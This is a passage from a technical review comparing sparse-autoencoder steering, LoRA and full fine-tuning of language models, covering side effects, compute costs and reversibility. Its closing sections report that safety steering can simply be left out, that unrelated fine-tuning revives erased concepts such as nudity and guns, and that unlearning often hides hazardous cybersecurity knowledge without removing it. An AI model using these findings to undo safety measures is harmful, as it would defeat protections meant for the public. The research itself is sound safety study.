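A rank-1 LoRA update, which adds $u\,(v^\top z)$ to a layer's output for an input $z$, can also affect text unlike its training examples. Suppose a wedding token has the input $(2, 0)$, a soup token has the input $(0, 2)$, and training on wedding examples produces $v = (1, 0.5)$. The update then changes the wedding token's output by $2u$ and the soup token's by $u$. Setting $v = (1, 0)$ would have the same effect on the wedding token and leave the soup token's output unchanged, but the loss is the same for both choices of $v$ unless the training set includes text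 like the soup token's.

Subtracting a fixed amount of a decoder direction cannot leave the soup token unchanged in this way, but feature ablation can if the encoder is accurate. Ablation is therefore, in principle, the safest of these operations on unrelated text, though it was also among the weakest in the removal tests.

How much a model forgets depends heavily on the fine-tuning method. In the image tests, for example, ESD damaged much of the generator's ability to draw other things, while SalUn, which trains only selected weights, preserved nearly all of it.

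Fine-tuning can also add unwanted behaviour, as emergent misalignment shows. Xu and colleagues' measure of utility fell with stronger weight updates, as it did with stronger steering. SteerScope tested LoRA and full fine-tuning on the same knowledge and mathematics tests as steering. With all measures weighted equally, neither LoRA nor full fine-tuning had both a stronger effect and fewer side effects than prompting.

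### Lost knowledge and reasoning under SAE steering

In *Evaluating feature steering* (2024), an early attempt to measure how SAE steering affects a model's abilities, Anthropic steered Claude 3 Sonnet with 29 features related to social bias and politics and tested it on general and medical knowledge. Steering strengths ranged from −20 to 20 in the study's own units. Accuracy changed little between −5 and 5. Outside that range it fell sharply, and at the extremes the model was sometimes unusable.

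The same range held for all 29 features, which surprised the experimenters. It may not hold for other features, since these were a small sample of related features from a dictionary of millions. The tests were also multiple-choice, and estimating each answer from ten samples made the results too noisy to reveal small losses.

Steering can have side effects even when the model's answers are intact. *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* found that steering Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, made it refuse more harmless requests and lowered its scores for factual recall and reasoning. The model never refused a question on the recall and reasoning tests, so refusals do not explain the lower scores.

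The losses were larger in *Mind the Performance Gap* (Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues, 2026), which tested Auto Steer, an automatic steering tool made by the interpretability company Goodfire. A developer gives the tool a short description such as "be funny". The tool generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds SAE features that distinguish them, and computes a value for each feature. Sprejer and colleagues tried 14 descriptions on Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B while the models reasoned through 171 multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. An AI judge rated behaviour and coherence from 1 to 5.

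| Method | Behaviour, 8B | Coherence, 8B | Correct, 8B (%) | Behaviour, 70B | Coherence, 70B | Correct, 70B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 2.8 | 4.6 | 64.1 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 85.5 |
| Prompting | 3.0 | 4.6 | 66.2 | 3.1 | 4.9 | 86.9 |
| Auto Steer | 3.3 | 2.2 | 46.3 | 3.6 | 3.9 | 73.4 |
| Both | 3.9 | 2.5 | 52.9 | 3.3 | 4.4 | 79.0 |

Sprejer and colleagues emphasise that accuracy was lower with Auto Steer than with prompting (46 versus 66 per cent, and 73 versus 87 per cent). Compared with the unsteered models, Auto Steer reduced accuracy by about 18 points in the smaller model and 12 in the larger.

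The averages hide large differences between behaviours. Steering the 8B model to be concise left accuracy at 60.8 per cent, but steering it to be humorous reduced accuracy to 32.2 per cent and coherence to 1.4. Steering it to be educational gave an accuracy of 24.7 per cent, about the same as guessing on four-option questions. The unsteered model was already concise or formal much of the time, so steering it towards those styles had less to change.

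It's less clear that steering destroyed the model's knowledge. Some of the loss in accuracy came from replies, mostly incoherent ones, that were counted as wrong because they didn't mark a choice in the required way. The correlation between coherence and accuracy was also modest, about 0.30 in both models.

Prompting looks almost free of side effects here partly because it barely changed the behaviour. In the 70B model, it raised the average behaviour rating by only 0.02 points, while Auto Steer raised it by 0.48. A fair comparison would weaken Auto Steer until both methods raised the rating equally, but Sprejer and colleagues tested only its default strength. They acknowledge that a lower strength might preserve more accuracy, and that the default may have been less extreme for the larger model. Auto Steer also changes several features at once, which can do more damage than changing one.

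### Changes in unrelated opinions and biases

A steered model can pass tests of knowledge and still behave differently on subjects the developer did not have in mind. Anthropic looked for such changes within the range of steering strengths that left Claude 3 Sonnet's accuracy intact. When it raised the strength of a feature labelled "gender bias awareness" from −5 to 5, measured gender bias rose by 10 per cent and age bias by 13 per cent, although the feature does not necessarily activate on text about age.

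The label was also misleading about the direction of the effect, since a reader might expect a feature for awareness of gender bias to make the model less biased.

Political features had similar effects. Over the same range, a feature for opposition to abortion increased anti-abortion answers by 50 per cent, as expected from its label. It also increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 per cent, far more than the 3.9 per cent from a feature about immigration itself. Anthropic suggests that the underlying concepts may be correlated. If so, fine-tuning on anti-abortion text could easily have the same side effect, but Anthropic did not test fine-tuning. In limited tests on these two subjects, prompting was about as prone to unintended effects as steering.

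Raising a feature for "multiple perspectives and balance" from 0 to 5 lowered measured age bias by 17 per cent and disability bias by 7 per cent without reducing accuracy on the bias test. A similar feature for neutrality reduced bias in all nine categories, though it may have slightly reduced accuracy. Developers would have to test features to find the ones that help, because others with plausible labels made bias worse.

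### Damage that automatic checks miss

Developers who try many features and strengths usually rely on software to discard broken text. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen showed that a common kind of check can miss much of it. Their first detector flagged a reply if it had fewer than 20 characters, repeated one word six times in a row, or repeated one character 21 times in a row. A reply that keeps repeating whole phrases passes all three tests.

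They therefore also measured lexical diversity, the number of different words divided by the total number of words, and compared it with the unsteered model's on the same prompts. They counted a reply as intact only if it never repeated a five-word sequence and its lexical diversity was above 0.6.

At a strength of 500, the feature labelled as AI self-disclaimers had seemed to make Qwen3-1.7B write like a contemplative philosopher, but these measures showed that most of the replies were damaged. The first detector had flagged none of the 96 replies, but their diversity was only 46 per cent of normal and 12 were intact, compared with 89 without steering. Gemma 2 2B's replies remained sound by the same measures when it switched to a collective "we", with diversity at 98 per cent of normal and 89 per cent of replies intact. A feature's label can therefore fail to describe its effect at another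 strength even when the text is sound, but a developer needs a good measure of coherence to tell a new style from a breakdown.

Another common check measures the probability that the unsteered model assigns to each reply. This can be misleading, because recycled phrases are easy to predict and get a high probability, while a fluent reply in a new style gets a low one. A filter that keeps the most probable replies could therefore discard the successful ones. Measuring diversity is not enough by itself either. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen subtracted one set of three features, diversity rose to 117 per cent of normal, even though the first detector flagged more than half the replies.

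That result came from a follow-up to their experiment on recipes and tyre-changing instructions, in which subtracting three features together had produced placeholder words. To test whether any three features would do this, they subtracted five other sets of three, matched for overlap and total size. None of the 360 replies contained the placeholder pattern, but all five sets damaged text in other ways, and the first detector flagged between 8 and 54 per cent of replies.

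As the earlier comparison showed, random directions of matched size rarely produced placeholders, but in Qwen3-1.7B they lowered diversity to 65 per cent of normal. Subtracting a single feature with a matching amount of distortion had the same effect on diversity, and subtracting the three features together lowered it to 56 per cent. In this model, the three features differed from random directions mainly in the kind of damage they did, rather than the amount.

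In Llama 3.1 8B, feature directions did much more harm than random ones, and the number of features mattered less than this difference. Subtracting three features at a strength of 10 broke 20.8 per cent of replies on unrelated tasks, while subtracting one at that strength broke none. When the single feature's strength was raised to make the total change as large as with three, 12.5 per cent of replies broke, and the samples were too small to show whether three features were still worse. Random directions of that size broke none of 120 replies. Much of the harm from combining features in this model therefore came from the larger total change, so a developer who subtracts several wedding features should usually lower the strength of each.

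### Predicting which features will steer cleanly

Testing every candidate feature on every ability would take a great deal of work, so a forecast made before steering would be useful. Duan tried to predict two properties of a feature's effect from statistics such as the crowding of its decoder direction. Stability measures whether the feature changes the token scores in the same way in different contexts:

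$$S_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left|\cos\!\left(\Delta y_n,\ \overline{\Delta y}\right)\right|$$

Here $\Delta y_n$ is the change in the token scores in context $n$, and $\overline{\Delta y}$ is the average change over all $N$ contexts. If a wedding feature raises the score of "bride" by 2 in one context and the score of "cake" by 2 in another, the changes are $(2, 0)$ and $(0, 2)$, and their average is $(1, 1)$. Each change has a cosine of 0.71 with the average, so the stability is 0.71. A feature that had the same effect in both contexts would have a stability of 1.

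The second property, collateral change, is the number of features at a later layer that move by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the token scores. Without the division, features that hardly do anything would score well just because they cause few side effects.

Duan trained a simple regression on some features, used it to rank others, and steered with the highest- and lowest-ranked ones in new contexts. Each group had 25 to 32 features.

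| Model | Stability, predicted clean | Stability, predicted messy | Collateral change, predicted clean | Collateral change, predicted messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.21 | 0.28 |

The ranking worked for both collateral change and stability only in GPT-2 Small. The difference in collateral change in Pythia could easily be due to chance, as could the differences in stability in Gemma and Llama. The most useful result for a modern model is from Llama, where the features predicted to be clean caused about a quarter less collateral change for the same size of effect. When Duan repeated the test with a Llama dictionary four times as large, the features predicted to be clean were more stable but no longer caused less collateral change.

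These forecasts cannot yet be used to predict that a model will get worse at mathematics, because a change in a later feature may not visibly affect what the model writes. Duan also steered at a strength of 1, whereas Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used strengths of up to 400 in Gemma 2 2B. In GPT-2 Small, the advantage in collateral change had already faded by a strength of 2.

### Predicting changes in behaviour

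In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) predicted changes in behaviour directly, but for difference-in-means vectors instead of decoder directions. They defined 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and showing initiative, and built a steering vector for each in Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In each model, about 50 vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were built for. The researchers steered with each of these vectors at five strengths that did not break the text, and an AI judge rated the replies from 1 to 4 for all 67 behaviours.

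Each vector also changed 22 to 33 other behaviours on average, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points over the range of strengths, while random directions changed ratings by only about 0.007. A single pattern accounted for about 64 per cent of the variation. Steering tended to make replies either more elaborate or more terse, and many other ratings changed along with this. Ong and colleagues also cite several studies in which steering for harmless purposes weakened a model's refusals.

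Similarity between steering vectors explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in side effects, whichever measure of similarity was used. Cosine similarity is symmetric, so it can't account for side effects that differ by direction, as they often did. In Gemma 3 4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs of behaviours that affected each other, 18 to 26 per cent had effects with opposite signs like these.

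Ong and colleagues therefore used different vectors for causing a behaviour and for detecting it, much as an SAE has separate decoder and encoder directions. Their forecast for the effect of steering behaviour $i$ on behaviour $j$ is

$$\hat{M}_{ij} = r_j^\top W v_i$$

where $v_i$ is the steering vector and $W$ is a matrix that estimates how a change at the steered layer appears a few layers later. The vector $r_j$ is a linear probe that predicts the judge's rating of behaviour $j$ from the later activation. The researchers trained $W$ and the probes on about 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary replies per model, without any steering.

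The method correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease in 68 to 78 per cent of cases among the tenth of side effects it predicted to be largest. Always guessing the more common direction was right in 50 to 58 per cent. The method was much less accurate at ranking side effects. Its rankings had average rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.39 with the measured effects, although two halves of the measurements correlated with each other at 0.79 to 0.91. A developer can therefore use the predictions to decide what to test first, but not to replace the tests.

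The formula works with any steering vector, so a developer could replace $v_i$ with a wedding feature's decoder direction and reverse the sign to subtract it. We don't know whether the forecasts would be as accurate, because Ong and colleagues tested only vectors built from contrasting prompts, at strengths where the effects were close to linear. Several of the worst failures of SAE steering happened at strengths where the effects were not close to linear.

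## How much data and computation does each need?

Training an SAE takes many thousands of times as much computation as fine-tuning a model to express one concept. But each layer of a model needs only one SAE, and a developer who can download it doesn't have to train it. Which approach takes less computation depends on whether a public SAE exists, how many concepts the developer wants to steer, and how much testing each concept needs.

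### Training the SAE

Lieberum and colleagues trained the smallest SAEs in *Gemma Scope*, with about 16,000 features, on 4 billion tokens each. The largest, with about a million features, took 16 billion each, and the rest took 8 billion. The release has more than 2,000 SAEs, counting versions of the same SAE with different sparsity. Training all of them took over 20 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Google DeepMind (2024) also gives the total as about 15 per cent of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B.

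A single SAE needs much less computation. On eight of Google's TPUv3 chips, Lieberum and colleagues processed a batch of 4,096 activations in 45 milliseconds for an SAE with 131,000 features. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours. That time excludes running Gemma to produce the activations. The team did this once and saved the activations to disk. The activations from one layer of Gemma 2 9B filled about 100 tebibytes, and the whole project stored about 20 pebibytes, roughly 200 times as much. Storing activations for 10 to 100 days was still at least ten times cheaper than recomputing them.

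*Gemma Scope 2* was larger still. McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data and trained over a trillion parameters, although these totals include related networks that approximate a model's MLP layers.

Researchers often train SAEs on far less data. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) trained SAEs with 16,000 and 32,000 features for Gemma 2 2B on about 29 million tokens, and *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) used 50 million tokens for its comparison SAEs. These were experiments on SAE design, so they don't show that training on so few tokens produces good steering directions.

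In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026) trained SAEs on a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B with 128 million to 1.28 billion tokens. The tenfold increase in data raised the explained variance only from 63.9 to 65.3 per cent for SAEs with 16,000 features, but from 67.3 to 72.0 per cent for those with 128,000.

They also found that an SAE can train on the same activations many times. With the largest budget and 16,000 features, 20 million different activations, each used 64 times, came within half a percentage point of the best result. This cut storage from 9.5 tebibytes to about 153 gibibytes. The computation falls by a smaller factor:

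$$\frac{N\,(C_{\text{gen}} + C_{\text{SAE}})}{U\,C_{\text{gen}} + N\,C_{\text{SAE}}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of training tokens, $U$ is the number of different activations, $C_{\text{gen}}$ is the computation needed to produce one activation, and $C_{\text{SAE}}$ is the computation needed to train the SAE on it. Producing an activation at this layer takes about 8 billion arithmetic operations. Training the SAE on it takes about 0.8 billion operations with 16,000 features and 6.4 billion with 128,000. By the formula, total computation falls by a factor of about 9.5 for the small SAE. The large one needs 160 million different activations, so its computation falls by a factor of only about 1.9. Koriagin and colleagues did not measure running time, and they judged the SAEs by reconstruction and interpretability, not by steering.

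### Which models have public SAEs?

The main public collections of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) cover Google's Gemma models and Alibaba's Qwen models. The Qwen team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) has SAEs for every layer of seven models.

| Collection | Models | Version of the model | Layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Gemma Scope* | Gemma 2 2B and 9B | Base, plus instruction-tuned 9B at three layers | All |
| *Gemma Scope* | Gemma 2 27B | Base | Three |
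| *Gemma Scope 2* | Gemma 3, from 270M to 27B | Base and instruction-tuned | All |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3 1.7B, 8B and 30B; Qwen3.5 2B, 9B and 35B | Base | All |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen3.5 27B | Instruction-tuned | All |

Public SAEs also exist for Llama 3.1 8B. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, used 14 Nvidia H20 GPUs to train SAEs for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, and planned to release them. For steering, *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs with about 262,000 features at one of four depths in the network. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it* download page provides the few lines of code needed to load one.

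Most developers want to steer an instruction-tuned model, but many of these SAEs were trained on the base model, which has not yet been trained to answer requests. Lieberum and colleagues tested whether this matters by replacing activations in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B with SAE reconstructions. The base-model SAEs increased the model's loss only slightly more than SAEs trained on the instruction-tuned version did, but they explained a smaller share of the variance. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses existing features, and adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on the next token.

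If so, a base SAE should work well for weddings, but it may lack a feature for behaviour the model learned only during instruction tuning. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) relied on the reconstruction result to apply base SAEs to the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Two of the three SAEs that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen used for steering were also trained on base models. But good reconstruction does not guarantee good steering. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall and colleagues trained the base SAEs further on the instruction-tuned models' own replies to users, so developers no longer need to use a mismatched SAE for Gemma 3.

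### Setting up one concept

A developer who trusts a feature's label needs no examples, and sometimes one example is enough to find a feature. When a model drifted into Chinese while answering an English prompt, the Qwen team ranked the features by how active they were on that reply, found one for Chinese text and suppressed it. The model then answered in English. He et al. looked for refusal features using a single harmful request and a one-sentence refusal.

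Choosing the steering strength takes more work. *AxBench*'s sweep produced 140 answers of up to 128 tokens for each concept, which required 420 ratings from the AI judge. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen generated 4,000 replies of up to 256 tokens for each of two models to rank the features before steering. For Llama 3.1 8B, they halved the number of replies to keep the job under ten hours on a laptop.

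Fine-tuning always needs examples, but they can be cheap. *AxBench* fine-tuned on the 72 of its 144 examples that contained the concept. A language model wrote all 144 for less than $0.00006 each, or under one cent in total. Not needing labelled data is therefore a small advantage when a model can write the examples, and a larger one when they must come from experts or real users.

Computing a difference-in-means vector requires examples with and without the concept, but only forward passes through the model. Setting the vector's strength also requires a sweep. Yang and colleagues found with SteerScope that the number of examples matters more for some methods than for others.

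Full fine-tuning takes only about 1.5 times as many arithmetic operations per token as LoRA, but it needs much more memory because the training software usually stores a gradient and two running averages for every weight. Both *AxBench* and SteerScope limited full fine-tuning to 20 concepts to save computation.

### When does training an SAE pay off?

Suppose a developer has no public SAE for a 9-billion-parameter model like Gemma 2 9B and wants to steer many concepts. Training an SAE has a fixed cost $F$, and each concept then costs $c_{\text{SAE}}$ to set up, compared with $c_{\text{LoRA}}$ for a LoRA run. The SAE becomes cheaper once the number of concepts exceeds

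$$n^* = \frac{F}{c_{\text{LoRA}} - c_{\text{SAE}}}$$

A forward pass takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. Training takes about 6, or about 4 with LoRA, which does not compute gradients for the frozen weights. The example also assumes the following:

- The SAE has 131,072 features and trains on 8 billion tokens from the middle layer. With activations of 3,584 numbers, it has about 940 million parameters. Training it takes $4.5 \times 10^{19}$ operations, and producing the activations takes $7.2 \times 10^{19}$, so $F \approx 1.2 \times 10^{20}$.
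- The developer finds each feature by its label and runs a sweep of *AxBench*'s size. Generating 17,920 tokens takes $3.2 \times 10^{14}$ operations.
- LoRA trains on 72 examples of 200 tokens and goes through them ten times. These 144,000 tokens take $5.2 \times 10^{15}$ operations.

The result is about 24,000 concepts. It depends heavily on the assumptions, as the table shows. Each row changes only what it names.

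| Assumption changed | Concepts needed before the SAE is cheaper |
|---|---|
| None | 24,000 |
| LoRA goes through its examples once | 600,000 |
| LoRA needs 7,200 examples | 230 |
| SAE has 16,384 features and trains on 50 million tokens | 100 |
| Difference-in-means replaces LoRA, with 144 examples | 450,000 |
| A public SAE exists | 1 |

In two rows, the number of concepts is larger than the number of features in the SAE, so the SAE could never make up for the computation used to train it. Training an SAE only to obtain steering vectors makes little sense for a developer who already knows the concepts and can get examples of them, because a difference-in-means vector takes far less computation and did somewhat better in *AxBench*. *AxBench* also used methods of this kind to build dictionaries of vectors for 16,000 concepts, though these methods, unlike an SAE, require someone to list the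 concepts first.

Steering with a public SAE takes less computation than LoRA from the first concept onward only if choosing the feature is easy. Generating 4,000 replies of 256 tokens, as Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen did, would take about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ operations in this model, more than three times as many as the LoRA run. This figure excludes the AI judge, which adds further computation to the sweep.

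It also treats the two methods as equally good, although LoRA scored three to four times as high as SAE steering in *AxBench*. But a developer can use the same SAE for other work. The Qwen team used theirs to detect toxic text and to find benchmarks that test the same abilities, and such uses would share the data and computation needed to train it.

The LoRA run is small in absolute terms. Eight TPUv3 chips would finish it in about ten seconds if they ran as efficiently as they did on the *Gemma Scope* SAEs, though they would probably run less efficiently on such a small job.

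### Running the changed model

Once everything is set up, none of these methods adds much computation. The table gives approximate figures for generating one token with an 8-billion-parameter model whose activations have 4,096 numbers. The model itself needs about 16 billion operations.

| Method | Extra operations per token | Share of the model's own |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned weights or merged LoRA | 0 | 0 |
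| Adding a fixed vector at one layer | 4,096 | 0.00003% |
| Ablating one ReLU or JumpReLU feature | 16,000 | 0.0001% |
| Separate LoRA, rank 8, on every weight matrix | 42 million | 0.3% |
| Ablating one feature of a TopK SAE with 65,536 features | 540 million | 3.4% |

Merging a LoRA adds $BA$ to the original weights, so the merged model needs no extra computation at inference. A developer can also avoid extra computation when subtracting a fixed vector by building it into a bias, if the architecture allows it.

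Ablating a feature takes little computation with a ReLU or JumpReLU SAE because the software can compute that feature without the others. *AxBench* points out that a TopK SAE, the type used in *Qwen-Scope*, requires running the whole encoder to rank the features. The extra computation is proportionally larger in mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Qwen3 30B uses about 3 billion, so running its SAE's 128,000-feature encoder at one layer would add about 9 per cent to the computation per token. Subtracting a fixed multiple of the feature's decoder direction avoids this extra computation with any SAE.

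Operation counts are only a rough guide to speed. When a model generates text for a single user, reading the weights from memory usually takes longer than the arithmetic, and steering code can slow the model down by interrupting software that runs many layers as one optimised sequence. If a server offers many concepts, memory also matters. Merged LoRAs require a full copy of the model for each concept, about 16 gigabytes here at two bytes per weight. A separate LoRA of the size in the table takes about 42 megabytes, and a steering vector takes about 8 kilobytes.

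Steering requires software that can change a model's activations partway through the network, and fine-tuning requires access to the weights. Some companies fine-tune their closed models for customers, but customers who can only send text and receive replies cannot add a decoder direction unless the company offers steering as a service. For these customers, prompting is often the only alternative to fine-tuning.

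## How easily can each be undone?

Both steering and fine-tuning are reversible, since a developer can undo any fine-tuning by loading a saved copy of the original weights. Steering takes less effort to undo, and a developer can undo it for a single user, request or token. The table compares four arrangements, with sizes for an 8-billion-parameter model whose activations have 4,096 numbers.

| Arrangement | How to switch it off | What it can vary by | How to change its strength | What to keep to restore the original |
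|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector added at run time | Stop adding it | User, request or token | Change one number | Nothing |
| Vector folded into a bias | Put the old bias back | Nothing, within one copy of the model | Write a new bias | The old bias, about 8 kilobytes |
| Separate LoRA | Leave out the adapter | User or request, and in principle token | Multiply $BA$ by a different factor | Nothing |
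| Full fine-tuning | Load the old weights | Nothing, within one copy of the model | Blend the old and new weights | The old weights, about 16 gigabytes |

### Restoring the weights

A developer who folds a vector into a bias should save the old bias, because reversing the change later may not restore it exactly. Suppose the developer subtracts 4 from a bias of 0.01 in bfloat16, a common two-byte number format. The exact answer is −3.99, but the nearest number in the format is about −3.984. Adding 4 back then gives about 0.016 instead of 0.01. Merging a LoRA into the weights and subtracting it later can cause the same kind of rounding error.

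Changing the strength of full fine-tuning requires both the old weights $\theta_0$ and the new weights $\theta_1$:

$$\theta_m = \theta_0 + m\,(\theta_1 - \theta_0)$$

Setting $m = 0$ restores the original model, and $m = 0.5$ applies half of the weight change. This may not produce half the change in behaviour, just as halving a steering vector may not halve its effect.

### Different changes for different users

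A separate LoRA adapter offers much of the flexibility of run-time steering. *LoRA Land* (2024) describes a web application that served 25 fine-tuned versions of the language model Mistral-7B to thousands of users from a single GPU, loading each adapter when a request needed it. *Co-occurrence Patterns of LoRA Adapters in Production Diffusion Model Inference Services* (2026) found that 20.7 per cent of requests to a commercial image-generation service used one adapter, 1.6 per cent used several and the rest used none. Loading an adapter took 4.4 seconds on average, compared with 23.6 seconds to process a request without one, but the service could hide much of this delay by loading adapters early.

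Merging the adapter removes its small computational overhead but also most of this flexibility. *How Are Multi-Adapter LLM Serving Systems Evaluated?* (2026) notes that a merged copy of the weights serves only one adapter, whereas requests for different unmerged adapters can share a batch. A server can swap merged adapters between requests, but *A Note on LoRA* (2024) reports that this can cause noticeable delays. In tests of the serving system *S-LoRA* (2023), merging and switching worked well with up to two adapters, but with more it was slower than computing them separately.

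Full fine-tuning is the least flexible. According to *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (2026), the obvious way to serve several fully fine-tuned models requires keeping a complete copy of each in memory. Developers can save space by storing each model as compressed differences from the original, but the server must still apply the right differences before answering.

Steering can vary more finely than any of these. A developer can subtract a wedding direction for only one customer, only in the model's replies, or only on tokens where the wedding feature is active. Software could also switch a LoRA on and off between tokens, because the software computes $BA$ times the input separately for each token, but serving systems normally apply one adapter to a whole request.

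Separate changes are also easier to undo one at a time. A developer who suppresses talk of weddings, sport and politics with three vectors or three LoRAs can remove the one for sport and keep the others. If they train all three changes into the weights together, restoring only sport requires more training. Removing one vector can still alter how the others work, because the effects of several directions are not always additive.

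### Switching it off in mid-conversation

Removing a steering vector restores the original model at once, but the steering's effects on the current conversation remain. Suppose a model steered away from weddings has written three replies when the developer switches the steering off. The model still reads those replies as context. It also reuses the cached keys and values for the earlier tokens, which still reflect the steering in every attention layer after the edit.

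The developer can replace the cached values by running the unsteered model over the whole conversation again. For 4,096 tokens and an 8-billion-parameter model, this takes about $6.6 \times 10^{13}$ operations. Generating the same number of tokens takes roughly as many operations, but recomputing the cache is faster because the model can process the tokens in parallel. The steered replies remain in the conversation after the cache is recomputed, so a complete reset also requires deleting or rewriting them.

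The lasting effects that Zhu and Zhu found after brief steering could have come from either the cache or the text. Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, measured the effect of the cache alone. To make Qwen3-1.7B spend less time checking its own reasoning, Vitenko added a vector only at paragraph breaks, about 1 per cent of tokens. Vitenko then ran the same 789 finished answers through the model with and without steering and compared the probability of every token. For tokens immediately after a steered one, the median ratio between the two probabilities was 793. Steering could affect the other tokens only through the cache, and their median ratio was 1.00, with 99.1 per cent of ratios between 0.8 and 1.2.

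This suggests that cached values matter little when steering is sparse, even though the added vector was the same length as the activation. But the remaining 0.9 per cent amounts to about 22 tokens in an answer of average length, and one different word can change the rest of the answer. The result also can't be extended to steering at every token, as most of the SAE experiments did. Vitenko's vector came from edited text descriptions of the model's activations, not from an SAE.

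Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, steered Qwen3-8B through 20-turn conversations and kept the cache from one turn to the next. With a difference-in-means vector, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the target concept fell from 36 to 10 per cent. With the researchers' own method, which filters out variation shared with other concepts, it fell from 93 to 80 per cent. These results suggest that a long steered conversation may be harder to repair than a short one, but steering stayed on throughout, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly the model would have recovered once it stopped.

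Within the computation for a single token, steering is easier to reverse. Shih and colleagues added a vector at one layer and subtracted the same vector at a later one. The subtraction eliminated the intended effect in all fourteen cases they tested, unless it came late in the network, from about block 22 in Qwen and block 18 in Llama. So for much of the network, the effect still depended on the added vector itself. Subtracting the vector later does not change the keys and values that the layers in between already computed, so the steering can still affect later tokens.

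Steering can consist of a single edit to the key-value cache, as in *KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs*. To undo that edit during the reply, the developer has to restore the original keys and values and recompute those of every token generated since, because there is no ongoing steering to switch off.

Caches can also carry steering from one user to another. Requests that begin with the same instructions normally produce the same keys and values for that part, so serving software stores them once. *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture in LLM Serving* (2026) estimates that, for Llama 3.1 8B on one GPU, at most 15 requests of 4,096 tokens fit in memory without sharing, but 139 fit if 90 per cent of every prompt is the same. The software identifies the shared part by comparing tokens, which assumes that the same tokens always produce the same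 cached values.

Steering changes the keys and values a model computes for the same tokens. If the software compares only tokens when deciding whether to reuse a cache, it could reuse values computed with steering on for a user who has it off. To prevent this, the software can keep separate caches for steered and unsteered requests, or the developer can start steering only after the shared part of the prompt. LoRA and full fine-tuning also change the keys and values, so they need the same precaution. Removing a LoRA mid-conversation leaves its effects in the existing cache and in the text already written.

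### When the change should last

Easy reversal is a weakness when a developer wants a change to be permanent. If a company publishes a model with steering code that suppresses hazardous knowledge, anyone can run the model without the code. They can leave out a separate LoRA just as easily. Folding the vector into a bias makes the change part of the published weights, but it alters only a few thousand of the model's billions of parameters. The problem is smaller when the company keeps the weights on its own servers, because users can't switch off the steering.

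Changing the weights more extensively offers better protection, but later fine-tuning can weaken it. In *Erased but Recoverable*, Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026) started with versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 from which researchers had erased a concept by changing the weights. They fine-tuned these models on an unrelated task, drawing a particular dog, and tested whether the erased concept returned. The table gives the percentage of test prompts that produced the concept before and after one common type of fine-tuning. ESD and UCE appeared in the earlier image tests, Co-Erasing uses example images as well as text, and SHACE is the method Li and colleagues propose.

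| Erasure method | Gun, before | Gun, after | Nudity, before | Nudity, after | Van Gogh's style, before | Van Gogh's style, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 2 | 24 | 44 | 50 | 2 | 8 |
| UCE | 8 | 10 | 28 | 54 | 2 | 2 |
| Co-Erasing | 0 | 14 | 2 | 30 | 2 | 8 |
| SHACE | 0 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 4 |

The larger increases are hard to dismiss, especially because the fine-tuning was unrelated to the erased concepts. A user who fine-tuned a model only to make pictures of their dog could weaken a safety measure without knowing it. The small increases are weaker evidence. All the percentages for guns and Van Gogh's style are multiples of 2, which suggests about 50 prompts, so a rise of 6 points would be only three images. Some rates also fell after the same fine-tuning. ESD's rate for guns dropped from 47 to 24 per cent on one set of prompts designed to defeat the erasure.

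SHACE held up better, apparently because it leaves some of the model's attention heads unchanged during erasure. It protects the 30 heads that change least in ordinary fine-tuning, on the theory that later training tends to preserve them and would otherwise bring the concept back. Guns returned in 34 per cent of cases with no protected heads, but in 4 per cent with either 30 random heads or the 30 least stable ones protected. The choice of heads therefore mattered little on this measure, though it mattered more on prompts designed to defeat the erasure. Li and colleagues acknowledge that neither SHACE nor existing methods of this kind can guarantee protection against someone who deliberately retrains the model on the erased concept.

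They did not test steering, but its protection would be even weaker in this setting. Removing the steering code would make the model produce the concept as often as it originally did, without any fine-tuning.

Language models can also retain knowledge that fine-tuning seems to have removed. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge, and found that most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, some of the models scored close to 25 per cent on four-option questions, about the same as guessing. The report adds that, by another measure, 14 of the 23 models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

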